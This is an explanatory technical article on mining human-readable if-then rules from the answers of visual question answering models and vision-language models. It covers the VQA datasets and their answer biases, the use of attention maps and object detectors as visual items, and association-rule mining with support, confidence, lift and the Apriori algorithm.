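# Extracting human-readable rules from the behaviour of visual question answering models

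## What a visual question answering model does and what a rule about it states

A visual question answering (VQA) model takes an image and a question about it in ordinary language, and returns an answer. Nearly all such models are neural networks, and a person can't tell from reading their millions or billions of learned parameters why a certain photograph and the question "What sport is this?" lead to the answer "tennis". Rule extraction is an attempt to explain the answers without reading the parameters. A researcher collects many cases, each consisting of a question, an image and the model's answer, and searches them for if-then patterns, such as "if the question contains these words and the image shows this object, the answer is usually that".

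Questions about images vary considerably in what they require. *Explicit Bias Discovery in Visual Question Answering Models* (Manjunatha, Saini and Davis, 2019) gives three examples. "What time is it?" requires reading a clock face, and "What is the title of the top book?" requires reading text. A model can do well on the third, "What color is the grass?", which appears to require recognising a colour, by always answering "green", because the grass in the paper's photographs is mostly green. A correct answer to the grass question therefore doesn't show whether the model used the image, since it receives the same score in both cases.

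The habit of answering "green" is a shortcut. Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, use this term for a statistical regularity that yields correct answers without the behaviour the task is supposed to require. People who extract rules from a VQA model mainly hope to find shortcuts.

### The older design and the current one

Manjunatha and colleagues ran most of their experiments on a model that *Show, Ask, Attend, and Answer* (Kazemi and Elqursh, 2017) presented as a simple but strong baseline. It treats VQA as classification, choosing one answer from a fixed list. An image-recognition network converts the picture into a 14 by 14 grid with 2,048 numbers in each cell. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) processes the question word by word and condenses it into 1,024 numbers. The model then uses the question to compute two sets of weights for the grid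 cells, a step known as attention, and takes a weighted average of the cells with each set. The last layers combine both averages with the question's numbers and assign a probability P(a | I, q) to each candidate answer a, given the image I and the question q. The model returns the candidate with the highest probability.

The 3,000 candidates are the most frequent answers in the training data. They cover 92% of the answers in the validation set (the questions held back from training) of the first VQA dataset. The model can never return a book title that is missing from the list, even if the title is legible on the cover.

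Most current systems are vision-language models, general models that take images and text as input and write free text. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a typical design, used in an open-weight family of models from Alibaba. A vision encoder converts the image into features, a small "merger" network compresses each two-by-two block of features into a single vector, and a large language model processes these vectors. *A failure of Imagination* (2026), which describes the preceding generation, Qwen2.5-VL, explains that the vectors for image patches enter the language model's context exactly as the vectors for words do. The language model then writes its answer piece by piece instead of choosing from a list of answers.

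The newer design, a vision-language model, can return any book title, but it makes rules harder to state. In the older design, "tennis" is a single output, and two answers are either identical or different. A vision-language model may write "tennis", "They are playing tennis", or a paragraph on the history of the game, so someone has to decide which of these count as the same answer before a rule can include an answer.

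### VQA v1 and v2

*VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) defined the task in the form that later work adopted and introduced the dataset now known as VQA v1. The main part of the dataset has 204,721 photographs of everyday scenes from the MS COCO collection. Crowd workers were told to stump an imaginary smart robot and wrote three questions for each photograph. Ten other workers answered each question, and about 89% of the answers are a single word. A model's answer scores min(n/3, 1), where n is the number of workers who gave that answer, so one match earns a third of the credit and three or more earn full credit. When papers in this field report that a model answers 43% of questions correctly, the 43% is an average of these scores.

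The answers were unevenly distributed. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) report in *Making the V in VQA Matter* that "tennis" was right for 41% of the questions starting "What sport is" and "2" for 39% of those starting "How many". Some of the imbalance arose because the workers looked at the photograph while writing their questions, and people rarely ask whether there is a clock tower in a picture that has none. Answering "yes" to every question that begins "Do you see a", without reading the rest of the question or looking at the image, scores 87%.

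Goyal and colleagues built VQA v2 to weaken these habits. For each question in v1, they showed a worker the 24 images most similar to the original, as measured by the features of an image-recognition network, and asked the worker to pick one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. Ten new workers then answered the question for the chosen image. The resulting dataset pairs each question with two similar images that have different answers. A model that receives only the question gives the same answer for both images, so it gets at least one wrong. VQA v2 has about 1.1 million image-question pairs, including 214,354 in the validation set, which much of the later work on rules uses.

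The balancing was incomplete. Workers found no suitable partner image for 22% of the questions, and for about 9% the new majority answer was the same as the old one. Some failures occurred because the object in question was too small to appear in the neighbouring images as well. Others involved questions like "What color is the banana?", for which photographs with a different answer are rare. A model that guesses the usual answer does best on questions like these, and they stayed in the dataset without a partner image that has a different answer.

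### Why researchers suspected rules

Goyal and colleagues also trained a model on the questions alone and compared it with others on both versions of the dataset. The scores below are percentages on the validation set, and each model was trained and tested on the same version. The third row is a model similar to the language-only one but with image features added, and the last row is the winner of the 2016 VQA Challenge.

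| Model | VQA v1 | VQA v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most common answer ("yes") | 27.38 | 24.04 |
| Language-only | 48.21 | 43.01 |
| Similar design, with the image | 54.40 | 51.62 |
| Challenge winner, with the image | 60.36 | 59.14 |

Even on the balanced v2, the language-only model reached 83% of the score of its counterpart with the image. Manjunatha and colleagues start from this result. They drew 200 random questions from v2 and judged that 88% of the language-only model's answers were plausible, whether right or wrong. For example, the model answered "owl" when asked what kind of bird was on a branch, where the annotators had "sparrow". It answered "sunglasses" when asked what a girl had on her face, where the annotators had "nothing". One implausible answer was "electric" for a brand of stove. They infer from this that the model picks out key words and maps them to answers through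 something like a series of rules.

The inference is reasonable, but the 88% is weaker support for it than it may seem. They call their standard of plausibility harsh without defining it, and a sample of 200 leaves a margin of error of four or five percentage points either way. More importantly, a plausible answer only has to be of the right type. A model that has learned to answer "kind of bird" with the name of a bird has picked up a regularity, but possibly one that no short list of rules would reproduce.

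Human scores are better evidence that the regularities belong to the dataset. When Agrawal, Lu and colleagues asked workers to answer v1 questions without the image, the workers scored 40.81%, compared with 83.30% when they could see it. The best language-only model in the same paper scored 50.39% on another portion of the test questions. Training on several hundred thousand answered questions from the same source seems to have helped the model more than common sense helped the workers. On "How many" questions, one of the paper's models scored 43.78% from the question alone and 40.33% with the image added.

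Models that do receive the image can still make little use of it. Agrawal, Batra and Parikh (2016), in *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models*, tested three of them on v1: one without attention, one with attention, and the challenge winner from the table. Given only the first half of a question's words, the models gave the same answer as they did to the full question in 40%, 49% and 45% of cases, respectively. The paper also tested them on 263 questions that each occur with at least 25 different images. The model without attention gave the same answer for at least half of the images on 56% of these questions, and the other two did so on 42% and 40%.

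A model that repeats an answer across images is not necessarily wrong, since the images may share that answer. People tend to ask "What covers the ground?" about pictures of snow, for example. On questions where a model gave the same answer for just over half of the images, its accuracy was higher than its average over the whole validation set (73% against 60% for the challenge winner). Agrawal, Batra and Parikh accept that this behaviour is in a sense correct for a model trained to capture the statistics of its dataset.

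All these models are long obsolete, but researchers still test models by withholding the image, and current models give mixed results. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, ran four frontier models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on six well-known benchmarks without the images. On average the models kept 70–80% of their normal accuracy, and they often described in detail images they had not been given. Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, found a much larger drop when they tested six smaller open-weight models on 540 images from existing benchmarks. On the original questions for these images, the models scored 40–69% with the image and 5–9% without. The two studies used different models and questions, so their results don't contradict each other. The choice of questions alone can make a very large difference. In *Teaching Vision-Language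 Models to Decline* (2026), which covers ten domains, the accuracy gained from the image ranges from about 1 percentage point in one domain to 77 in another.

### What a rule is, and three places to get one

A rule in this literature has two parts. The antecedent is a set of question words and visual features, and the consequent is an answer. An example from Dancette and colleagues is

{what, sport, racket in the image} → tennis

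The rule applies whenever the question contains both words, anywhere and in any order, and the image contains a racket, wherever it is and whoever is holding it. It describes a frequency and allows exceptions. The antecedent matches 667 cases in the VQA v2 training set, and the annotators' answer is "tennis" in 98.05% of them. One exception, from the validation set, is the question "What sport field is in the background?", asked about an image of a racket with a soccer field behind it. A person would answer "soccer", but the rule gives "tennis" because a set of words cannot represent the phrase "in the background".

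Manjunatha and colleagues give a rule that looks almost the same: {what, sport, playing, tennis player in the image} → tennis. Its meaning is different, because here "tennis" is the answer a particular model returned. They ran the Kazemi and Elqursh model over the whole v2 validation set, recorded its answers and the part of each image where its attention was concentrated, and mined the rules from that record. They present the method as needing only a set of responses and no access to the model itself. That is true of the mining, but the attention maps they used had to come from inside the model.

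Rules extracted from a model's recorded answers describe the model directly, but they capture only patterns in those answers. For example, nearly every photograph of a tennis player shows a game of tennis. A model that recognised the game from the court, the net and the players' posture would answer "tennis" in the same cases as one that reacted only to the racket, and their recorded answers would yield the same rule.

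Dancette and colleagues instead mined the training data, using the annotators' answers rather than a model's. Their rules therefore don't depend on any model, and describe shortcuts that a model trained on this data could have learned. To examine whether a given model did learn one, they use cases where the rule gives the wrong answer.

Another method is to experiment by changing the question or the image, running the model again and noting which parts of the input keep its answer the same. The rules known as anchors come from this method. They also describe the model directly, and they give evidence about what its answer depends on, which a record of past answers cannot establish. The method requires being able to run the model many times.

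The survey *Towards Explainable and Interpretable Multimodal Large Language Models* (Dang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) defines explainability as the analysis of a model's behaviour from outside and after the fact. By this definition, all three routes are forms of explainability. The survey reserves "interpretability" for internal structures that people can understand as they stand.

For vision-language models, finding rules through the training data has become the hardest approach. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, distinguish two kinds of shortcut that let a model answer without the image. Statistical shortcuts come from patterns in a benchmark's own questions and answers. In VSI-Bench, a set of questions about the layout of rooms in videos, more than half of the counting questions have the answer "2", much as in VQA v1. Knowledge-based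 shortcuts come from the text on which the language model was originally trained, such as the usual height of a refrigerator. Brown and colleagues trained a text-only model on part of each benchmark and tested it on the rest. Training added 17.9 points to its score on VSI-Bench. It added nothing on MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions, but GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions in MMMU without the image. Mining a benchmark's questions and answers can reveal the shortcut of answering "2", but the refrigerator's height would have to come from the model's own answers, or from a pretraining corpus that is far larger than VQA v2 and that developers seldom release.

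## Turning questions, images and answers into a table

Rule mining starts from a table in which each row is one case, recorded as a set of items. An item is a question word, a visual feature or an answer. The format comes from database research, where a typical row lists the products in one customer's shopping basket and the algorithm finds products that people buy together.

A program splits the question into words and puts each one into the row. It also adds the answer, marked to distinguish it from the question words. Manjunatha and colleagues use an asterisk, so the answer red* is a different item from the word "red" in a question. The image is harder to convert than the text because a photograph isn't already divided into separate items. The researcher has to choose a vocabulary of visual items, and no rule can mention a feature that the vocabulary leaves out.

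### A vocabulary of image patches

Manjunatha and colleagues derived their vocabulary from the photographs. The COCO collection comes with boxes that mark the objects in each image, and an extension, COCO-Stuff, covers background material such as sky and grass. They used these boxes to cut 300,000 patches out of the COCO training images, resized each patch to 224 by 224 pixels and passed it through ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that their VQA model also uses. The network converts each patch into a list of numbers, called its features, and patches that look alike tend to get similar lists.

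They then sorted the patches into 1,250 clusters with the k-means algorithm. The algorithm places 1,250 centres among the feature lists, assigns each patch to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its patches, and repeats the last two steps until the clusters stop changing. Each cluster is a visual word and contains 240 patches on average. The idea of treating image fragments like words in a text goes back to a 2003 paper by Sivic and Zisserman on searching videos.

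Manjunatha and colleagues fixed the number of clusters in advance, but not their content. Many clusters correspond to common objects in COCO, such as zebras, buses and pizza. Others show activities or odd combinations, including people eating, cats standing on toilets, and people in front of chain-link fences. Manjunatha and colleagues welcome these more specific clusters. If the model answers "eating" to "What is she doing?", a visual word for people eating makes a more informative rule than one for people in general.

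### From the attention map to a visual word

The next step is to choose a visual word for each case. Of the two sets of attention weights that the Kazemi and Elqursh model computes, Manjunatha and colleagues used the second, which forms a 14 by 14 map. They assume that the model focuses on exactly one part of the image, and look for the smallest box B that satisfies

Σ_{p in B} G(p) ≥ τ · Σ_p G(p), with τ = 0.3

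Here G(p) is the attention weight of grid cell p, and the sum on the right runs over the whole grid. The box must contain at least 30% of the total attention.

There are few enough boxes to try them all. A box consists of a run of neighbouring rows and a run of neighbouring columns. A grid with m rows has m runs of length one, m − 1 of length two, and so on down to a single run of length m, which adds up to m(m + 1)/2. The same reasoning gives n(n + 1)/2 runs for n columns. Any run of rows can go with any run of columns, so

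number of boxes = m(m + 1)/2 · n(n + 1)/2 = mn(m + 1)(n + 1)/4

A 14 by 14 grid contains 105 × 105 = 11,025 possible boxes. Manjunatha and colleagues listed them all once and, for each case, picked the smallest box with enough attention inside. They kept the threshold low because a higher one could require a larger box, which might include things unrelated to the question.

Finally, they cut the box out of the photograph, computed its ResNet-152 features and looked up the nearest visual word. In their main example, the question is "Which dessert are you tempted to try?" and the attention falls mostly on some donuts. The box around them maps to a visual word whose patches show donuts, and the model answers "donut". The row for this case is

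{which, dessert, are, you, tempted, to, try, *donut patch*, donut*}

Repeating this for the whole validation set produced a table with more than 40,000 distinct items.

Each row describes only a small part of what the model received from the image. Up to 70% of the weight in the second map may lie outside the box, and the first map isn't used, although it also contributes to the answer. Because each row has only one visual word, mining can't find a rule that depends on two separate objects. Manjunatha and colleagues note that the method extends easily to several regions, but they didn't try this.

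### Object labels from a detector

Dancette and colleagues identified the objects in each image with Faster R-CNN, a detector that draws boxes on an image and labels each box from a fixed list. They then coded each training example as a row of ones and zeros showing whether each of about 13,000 question words, 1,600 object labels and 3,000 answers was present.

The table is built without using a VQA model, so it can be reused to study any model trained on VQA v2. Its items already have names, so no one has to interpret clusters. Each row includes every detected object, so a rule can combine several, as in {doing, man, surfboard, hand} → surfing, where man, surfboard and hand are objects in the image.

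The drawback is that most of the objects in a photograph have nothing to do with the question. One resulting rule answers "yes" to any question whenever the image contains a frisbee, a tree, a hand and a cap. The attention box is meant to avoid this by keeping only the region that a particular model weighted for a particular question. Clusters can also capture distinctions that object names may miss. For example, the patch vocabulary has different visual words for a bright sky and a night sky, which the single label "sky" would merge. Recording only whether an object is present also discards quantity, so one giraffe and five giraffes produce the same item, which is a serious loss for "How many" questions.

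Dancette and colleagues repeated their analysis with COCO's own object annotations in place of the detector's labels. Combined into a single predictor, the rules reached 42.14% accuracy on the validation set, compared with 42.26% using the detector's labels, so detection errors seem to matter little for the overall score. However, the number of validation questions that no rule matched rose from 3,375 to about 15,100, probably because the annotations name fewer kinds of object than the detector does.

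### Errors in the visual items

Errors affect individual rules more than the overall score. Manjunatha and colleagues report that their method has difficulty with colours, because training makes a ResNet somewhat insensitive to them. Suppose a model answers "green" for fresh grass and "brown" for dry grass. If both patches fall into the same cluster, the table will show that the model usually answers "green" to questions about the colour of grass and sometimes answers "brown" for no visible reason, so the model would appear to rely on the question more than it does.

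Other errors come from clusters that are too broad. One rule links a visual word to the answer "Harley Davidson", but the patch printed beside it shows a motorbike of another make. The visual word records only that the image contained a motorbike, so the rule can't show whether the model recognised the brand or gives the same name to every motorbike. Another visual word, used in a rule for the toothpaste brand Colgate, groups toothbrushes with scissors. The paper illustrates each visual word with only two patches out of an average of 240, so a reader might see two toothbrushes and not realise that the cluster also contains scissors.

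A detector's mistakes are easier to recognise, since a person can check each label against the photograph. In one case that Dancette and colleagues print, the detector labelled a scooter as a skateboard, so the case matched a rule about skateboards that should not have applied.

A finer vocabulary would separate the scissors from the toothbrushes, but it would also spread the same cases over more items. Each item would then occur less often, so fewer patterns would be frequent enough for the mining step to keep.

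### Does attention show what the model used?

Even with a perfect vocabulary, the patch method assumes that the region with the most attention led to the answer. The model's design partly supports this assumption. The image reaches the last layers only through averages weighted by attention, so a cell with a weight near zero contributes almost nothing. However, each cell's features also carry information about its surroundings, and a high weight doesn't mean the answer would have changed without that cell.

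Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights explain the predictions of text models. They found that the weights often did not correlate with gradient-based measures of importance, which estimate how much a small change in each input would alter the output. They also found very different attention distributions that led to equivalent predictions. They argue that attention can't meaningfully explain an answer if the model would give the same answer while attending to other words.

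Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, reply that this depends on how explanation is defined, and that a fair test must consider the whole model. They propose four checks. The first replaces the learned weights with uniform ones, since attention can explain little if a model does equally well without it. The second measures how much the weights vary between training runs that differ only in their random seed. The third uses frozen weights from trained models as a diagnostic, and the fourth trains a complete model to reach similar predictions with different attention. The alternative distributions from the earlier test performed poorly on the diagnostic. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that Jain and Wallace had not disproved that attention is useful as an explanation, which is a weaker claim than that attention explains a model's answers.

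*Interpretable Visual Question Answering by Visual Grounding from Attention Supervision Mining* (Zhang, Niebles and Soto, 2018) compares the attention maps of three VQA models with maps made by people. The human maps came from an earlier study, in which annotators saw a blurred photograph with a question and its answer, and sharpened parts of the image until they thought someone else could answer the question. The measure was rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps order the regions of an image identically and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The models scored between 0.276 and 0.354, and the human score was 0.623.

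A low score doesn't prove that a map is misleading, because a model may use different parts of the image than people do. In the second half of the experiment, Zhang and colleagues retrained the models with an additional objective that rewarded attention to the relevant objects and regions, taken from the annotations of another dataset, Visual Genome. For the 2016 challenge winner, the correlation with human maps rose from 0.276 to 0.517, while accuracy on VQA v2 went from 62.27% to 62.24%. Two versions of the model with very different maps did almost equally well. Manjunatha and colleagues' procedure would probably assign them different visual words in many cases, and so produce different rules. Each map could still be right for its own version of the model, since the two versions may reach their answers differently despite their similar accuracy. But the experiment shows that a model's good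 answers are not evidence that its attention map is right.

Attention weights pose a further difficulty, particularly for rule mining. They always add up to one, so there is always a smallest box that contains 30% of the total. Even when a model answers from the question alone, its row still receives a visual word.

### What changes for a vision-language model

To build a table from a vision-language model's answers, a researcher first needs a way to group them. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) converts answers to lower case, strips the punctuation, reduces yes/no answers to "yes" or "no", and extracts the number from answers to counting questions. This works well for short answers, but it would leave "tennis" and "they are playing tennis" as separate items. Asking the model for a single word or phrase mostly avoids the problem, though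 the table then describes how the model behaves under that instruction. The model may also answer the same question differently on different runs. Mann and colleagues drew ten answers per question and measured how often the most common one occurred. A researcher could record the most common answer or switch off random sampling.

A vision-language model has no direct equivalent of the attention box, because it has dozens of layers, each with several attention heads that compute their own weights, and it produces new weights for every piece of text it writes. Hutchinson, Mehdaoui and Madhyastha (2026), in *Attention-Guided Saliency Maps for Interpreting Visualization Literacy in VLMs*, pool the attention over all heads and layers into one map for each piece of the answer. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, give a reason to be more selective about layers. They found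 that in LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open-weight model, the first layer spreads its attention almost evenly over the image, the next layers attend mainly to the text, and roughly layers 16 to 26 concentrate on small regions that tend to contain the evidence for the answer.

To find the useful layers of a given model, Liu and colleagues take about 100 questions for which people have marked the relevant part of the image. They score each layer by how well its attention separates the marked patches from the rest, keep the best 10% of layers and average their maps. If a patch has more than ten times the weight of every neighbour, they treat it as noise and replace its value with the average of its neighbours. The 30% box could be drawn on the resulting map as before. But this method selects the layers that agree with people, so the map will tend to look sensible whether or not the model relied on the regions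 it highlights.

Liu and colleagues also found that the deeper layers attend to the right evidence in many cases where the answer is wrong. A miner that paired the attended patch with the wrong answer would then record a connection that the model may not have made. Across three open-weight models, Mann and colleagues found almost no correlation between the shape of the attention map, such as how concentrated it was, and whether the answer was correct. Yet hiding the 30% of patches with the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points in one model and 11.3 in another. So the models need the attended patches, at least in some cases, but a sharply focused map doesn't indicate a well-founded answer.

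*AnswerMap (2026)* reports a more direct test on Qwen3-VL-4B. The experimenters took questions the model had answered correctly, greyed out the most highly rated eighth of each image, and asked again. The table below gives the percentage of answers that changed for questions about text in photographs (TextVQA) and about objects and their relations (GQA).

| How the deleted region was chosen | TextVQA | GQA |
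|---|---|---|
| AnswerMap | 53.4 | 22.4 |
| Occlusion (cover one cell at a time and record the effect) | 48.8 | 18.2 |
| Relevance traced back with gradients | 36.8 | 17.1 |
| Attention in the best layer | 18.8 | 3.0 |
| At random | 8.2 | 4.5 |

The attended region mattered about twice as much as a random one on TextVQA, but no more than a random one on GQA. The paper attributes this to "sink" patches, which attract much of the attention whatever the question. It was written to promote a competing method, so the comparison deserves some caution, but the large gap between attention and occlusion, an older method, doesn't depend on the new one.

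Deletion tests are unreliable when a model can answer from the question alone. As Ky, Ghamizi and Cordy (2026) point out in *Measuring Cross-Modal Synergy*, deleting even the correct region then changes nothing, so a perfect map gets the worst possible score. They instead measure the model's confidence f with and without each input and compute f(both) − f(image only) − f(question only) + f(neither), which is positive when the image and question together raise confidence by more than the sum of their separate effects. By this measure, methods based on attention did better than newer ones designed for vision-language models. But the best attention-based method, AttnLRP, traces an answer back through the whole network rather than just reading off the attention weights, so the result is little help to a procedure that draws a box on the raw attention map.

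Attention can be much more reliable in a component designed to find relevant regions. *Decompose, Look, and Reason (2026)* describes a model with such a component, called a "visual grounder". The model's accuracy on a visual search benchmark fell from 83.8% to 36.5% when the regions the grounder attended to were masked, but only to 77.7% when the same number of random regions were masked. Attention maps have to be tested separately for each model before they are used as a source of visual items, and a deletion test with a random control is a reasonable minimum.

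*AnswerMap* locates the thing a question asks about without using the model's attention. The method cuts the image into eight horizontal and eight vertical bands, shows the model each band on its own, and asks whether the thing is there, which takes 16 queries. The score of a cell is the probability of "yes" for its row multiplied by the probability of "yes" for its column. The method needs only the probabilities of the two answers, and the paper demonstrates it on GPT-6-sol, which outsiders can use only through OpenAI's interface. A researcher could crop the highest-scoring region and look up its visual word. If two objects fit the question, though, the empty cells where the row of one crosses the column of the other also score highly.

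The other option is to extend the approach of Dancette and colleagues by keeping the object labels but recording the model's answers instead of the annotators'. An open-vocabulary detector, which searches an image for whatever a user names in text, removes the limit of 1,600 labels, so the researcher could add "scooter" or "Harley Davidson" before building the table. Captions written by a vision-language model are another source of labels, and can include activities and relations as well as objects. Researchers have also begun to work on vocabularies taken from inside the models. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find? (2026)* cites a 2026 paper by Kadir, Alam and Sonntag on learning dictionaries of concepts for large vision-language models.

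Broader vocabularies bring their own errors, since a system that can name anything can also name things that are absent. In the *AnswerMap* experiments, Qwen3-VL-4B answered questions about whether particular objects were in an image, and 223 of its 4,006 "yes" answers, about one in 18, were wrong. If the captions come from the model under study, such errors enter the table as visual items, and a rule may then connect an answer to an object that exists only in the caption. Labels from an independent detector avoid this problem and work even for closed models. But they record what the detector finds in the photograph, so a rule built on them can name an object that the model never used.

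## Mining the rules and discarding weak ones

Once every case is a row of items, a program can look for rules by taking a set of question words and visual features, finding the rows that contain all of them, and counting the answers in those rows. There are far too many possible sets to try them all, so the program must skip most of them. It still tries so many that some of the patterns it finds will be coincidences.

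### Support, confidence and lift

Let n be the number of cases in the table, n(X) the number that contain every item in the antecedent X, n(a) the number with the answer a, and n(X, a) the number with both. For a rule X → a,

support = n(X, a) / n

confidence = n(X, a) / n(X)

lift = confidence / (n(a) / n)

*Fast Algorithms for Mining Association Rules* (Agrawal and Srikant, 1994) defines support and confidence this way for shops' sales records. Lift compares a rule's confidence with how often its answer occurs overall.

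The following ten cases are invented for illustration. The answers represent a model's output, and the question column leaves out small words such as "is" and "the".

| Case | Question words | Object in the image | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | what, color, grass | cow | green |
| 2 | what, color, grass | cow | green |
| 3 | what, color, grass | dog | green |
| 4 | what, color, grass | cow | brown |
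| 5 | what, color, bus | bus | red |
| 6 | what, color, bus | bus | green |
| 7 | what, animal | cow | cow |
| 8 | what, animal | dog | dog |
| 9 | grass, wet | cow | yes |
| 10 | street, wet | dog | yes |

Four cases contain both "color" and "grass", and the answer is "green" in three of them. The rule {color, grass} → green therefore has a support of 3/10 and a confidence of 3/4. Since "green" is the answer in four of the ten cases, the lift is 0.75/0.4, or about 1.9. The next table compares this rule with three others.

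| Rule | Support | Confidence | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| {color, grass} → green | 0.3 | 0.75 | 1.88 |
| {what} → green | 0.4 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| {cow in the image} → green | 0.2 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| {color, grass} → brown | 0.1 | 0.25 | 2.50 |

*A Tutorial on Statistically Sound Pattern Discovery* (Hämäläinen and Webb, 2017) explains that a lift of 1 means the two sides of a rule are independent. If the model answers "green" in 40% of the cases with a cow and in 40% of all cases, the cow makes no difference. A lift below 1 means the answer is less common when the antecedent holds.

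The rule for "brown" has the highest lift in the table, but it is based on a single case. Lift is a ratio, so one occurrence of a rare answer can make it very large. Hämäläinen and Webb also describe leverage, which uses a difference: n(X, a)/n − n(X)/n · n(a)/n. Leverage is 0.14 for {color, grass} → green and 0.06 for the rule for "brown".

The two VQA studies count support differently. Dancette and colleagues define a rule's support as the number of cases that match the antecedent, whatever their answer, which would be 4 for {color, grass} → green. Liu, Zhang and Wong (2011), in *Controlling False Positives in Association Rule Mining*, call this number the rule's coverage. Manjunatha and colleagues don't spell out their definition for rules, but their figures fit only a count of cases that match both the antecedent and the answer. They report a support of 2.33259 × 10⁻⁵ for one rule, which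 is 5 of the 214,354 validation questions, and a confidence of 0.71. If only 5 questions matched the antecedent, the confidence would have to be a multiple of 0.2, but 0.71 is what you get if 7 questions match the antecedent and 5 of those also have the rule's answer.

The difference affects the printed numbers more than which rules are selected. In *detect shortcuts*, the code that Dancette and colleagues released, the minimum support applies to the antecedent and answer together, but the program then stores the count of the antecedent alone as the finished rule's support.

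### Skipping most of the combinations

The ten invented cases contain 16 different items: seven question words, three objects and six answers. These items can form 2¹⁶ − 1 = 65,535 sets. The 40,000 items in Manjunatha and colleagues' table can form about 800 million pairs and more than ten trillion sets of three.

Agrawal and Srikant's Apriori algorithm avoids counting most of these sets. A set of items can't occur in more cases than any of its parts, so if "cow in the image" and "green" occur together too rarely, every larger set that includes both does too, and the program doesn't need to count it.

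Suppose the minimum is three cases. The search through the invented table then runs as follows.

1. The program counts all 16 items. Six of them occur at least three times: "what", "color", "grass", the cow, the dog and the answer "green".
2. It combines these six into 15 pairs, whereas the full list of items would give 120. Nine pairs reach the minimum. The cow and "green" occur together only twice, so that pair drops out.
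3. It forms only those sets of three whose pairs have all survived. There are seven, out of 560 possible ones, and all seven reach the minimum.
4. Two sets of four remain to be counted, and both are frequent enough. A set of five would have to include the cow and "green", so the search ends.

The program has counted 40 sets instead of 65,535. Earlier algorithms formed their candidates while reading the data, by extending a frequent set with other items from the same row. In a small example from Agrawal and Srikant, this approach counts five sets, while Apriori counts one. Agrawal and Srikant's algorithms were about three times as fast as the earlier ones on small problems and more than ten times as fast on large ones.

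To turn the frequent sets into rules, the program splits each set into an antecedent and a consequent, and divides the count for the whole set by the count for the antecedent. This requires no further counting, because every part of a frequent set is itself frequent, so the program already has both counts.

Both VQA studies did the counting with GMiner, a program that runs on graphics processors (GPUs). Manjunatha and colleagues chose it for its speed because their table had over 200,000 rows and 40,000 items. They use the name Apriori for the later step of forming rules. Most miners store the results for small sets and use them to count larger ones. According to *GMiner* (Chon, Hwang and Kim, 2018), the program instead counts each larger set directly from the single items. This repeats some work but saves memory, and it suits a GPU, which can carry out many simple calculations at once. On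 the paper's benchmarks, GMiner was usually faster than other methods by orders of magnitude.

### The filters

Most of the frequent sets produce useless rules, such as that questions containing "color" usually contain "what", or that cases with the answer "tennis" often have "sport" in the question. Both studies keep only rules whose conclusion is an answer. Manjunatha and colleagues justify this on the grounds that the question and the image cause the answer, not the other way round.

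The next filter removes rules below a minimum confidence. Manjunatha and colleagues set the minimum at 0.2, measured on the model's answers, and Dancette and colleagues set it at 0.3, measured on the annotators' answers. Both thresholds are low, since a rule with a confidence of 0.3 gives the wrong answer more than twice as often as the right one.

Manjunatha and colleagues describe no further filters. They searched the remaining rules for terms such as "what" and "sport" and printed a few instructive examples for each type of question. They don't report how many rules they chose from.

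Dancette and colleagues then keep only the rule with the highest confidence among those with the same antecedent. If the annotators answered "yes" to 70% of the questions containing "is" and "there", and "no" to 30%, only the rule for "yes" remains. The researchers also remove a rule if a shorter one, using only part of its antecedent, gives the same answer with higher confidence. In the invented table, they would remove {color, grass, cow in the image} → green, which has a confidence of 2/3, and keep {color, grass} → green, which has a confidence of 3/4 and applies to more cases.

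The released code differs slightly from this description. It also removes the longer rule when the two are equally confident, which is sensible, but it compares each rule only with antecedents that are exactly one item shorter. Suppose a rule has a confidence of 0.5, which falls to 0.3 when one item is added to the antecedent and rises to 0.4 when another is added. The code keeps the longest version because it is more confident than the middle one, even though the shortest is better than both. In a comment, the programmers call this "quite bad" because it leaves many useless rules in place. If the same code produced the published results, the number of rules is somewhat inflated.

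### Thresholds, and more rules than examples

Dancette and colleagues chose their thresholds by testing combinations of minimum support and minimum confidence. For each combination, they mined the training set, combined the resulting rules into a single predictor and measured its accuracy on the validation set. The best combination was a confidence of 0.3 and a support of 2.1 × 10⁻⁵, or about eight training examples. *detect shortcuts* also limits each set to five items, so a rule can have at most four items before its answer.

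Choosing thresholds on the validation set makes later results on that set look slightly too good, but the effect should be small with only two numbers to tune and 214,354 questions. The procedure also optimises the rules as a group, which is a more serious limitation. An unreliable rule does little harm to the combined predictor if better rules cover the same cases, so a good overall score doesn't show that eight examples are enough for any particular rule.

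With these settings, Dancette and colleagues obtained about 1.12 million rules from roughly 413,000 training examples. About 50,000 of the rules use only question words, 77,000 use only objects, and a million use both.

One of the word-only rules is {what, color, is, snow} → white. It matches 95 training questions, and the annotators answered "white" to about 91% of them. It matches 92 validation questions, with a confidence of 95.65%. The exceptions include a question about the colour of a snow suit, which was pink. As with the green grass, the rule doesn't show whether a model that answers "white" used the image.

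A dataset can contain more rules than examples because each example can support many rules. A question with 8 different words about an image with 20 detected objects has 28 items, which can form 24,157 different antecedents of one to four items. Each antecedent needs only a handful of other cases with the same answer to reach the minimum support. Many of the resulting rules are near-duplicates. For example, Dancette and colleagues mention a rule about "animals", "what" and a giraffe that overlaps with one that also includes "these".

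The filter for longer rules misses many of these duplicates. Adding an irrelevant item to an antecedent changes the confidence slightly by chance, and raises it about as often as it lowers it. If the confidence rises from 0.70 to 0.71, the longer rule stays in the collection. Hämäläinen and Webb describe statistical tests for whether such an improvement is larger than chance would produce, and a filter based on one of these tests would remove many more rules.

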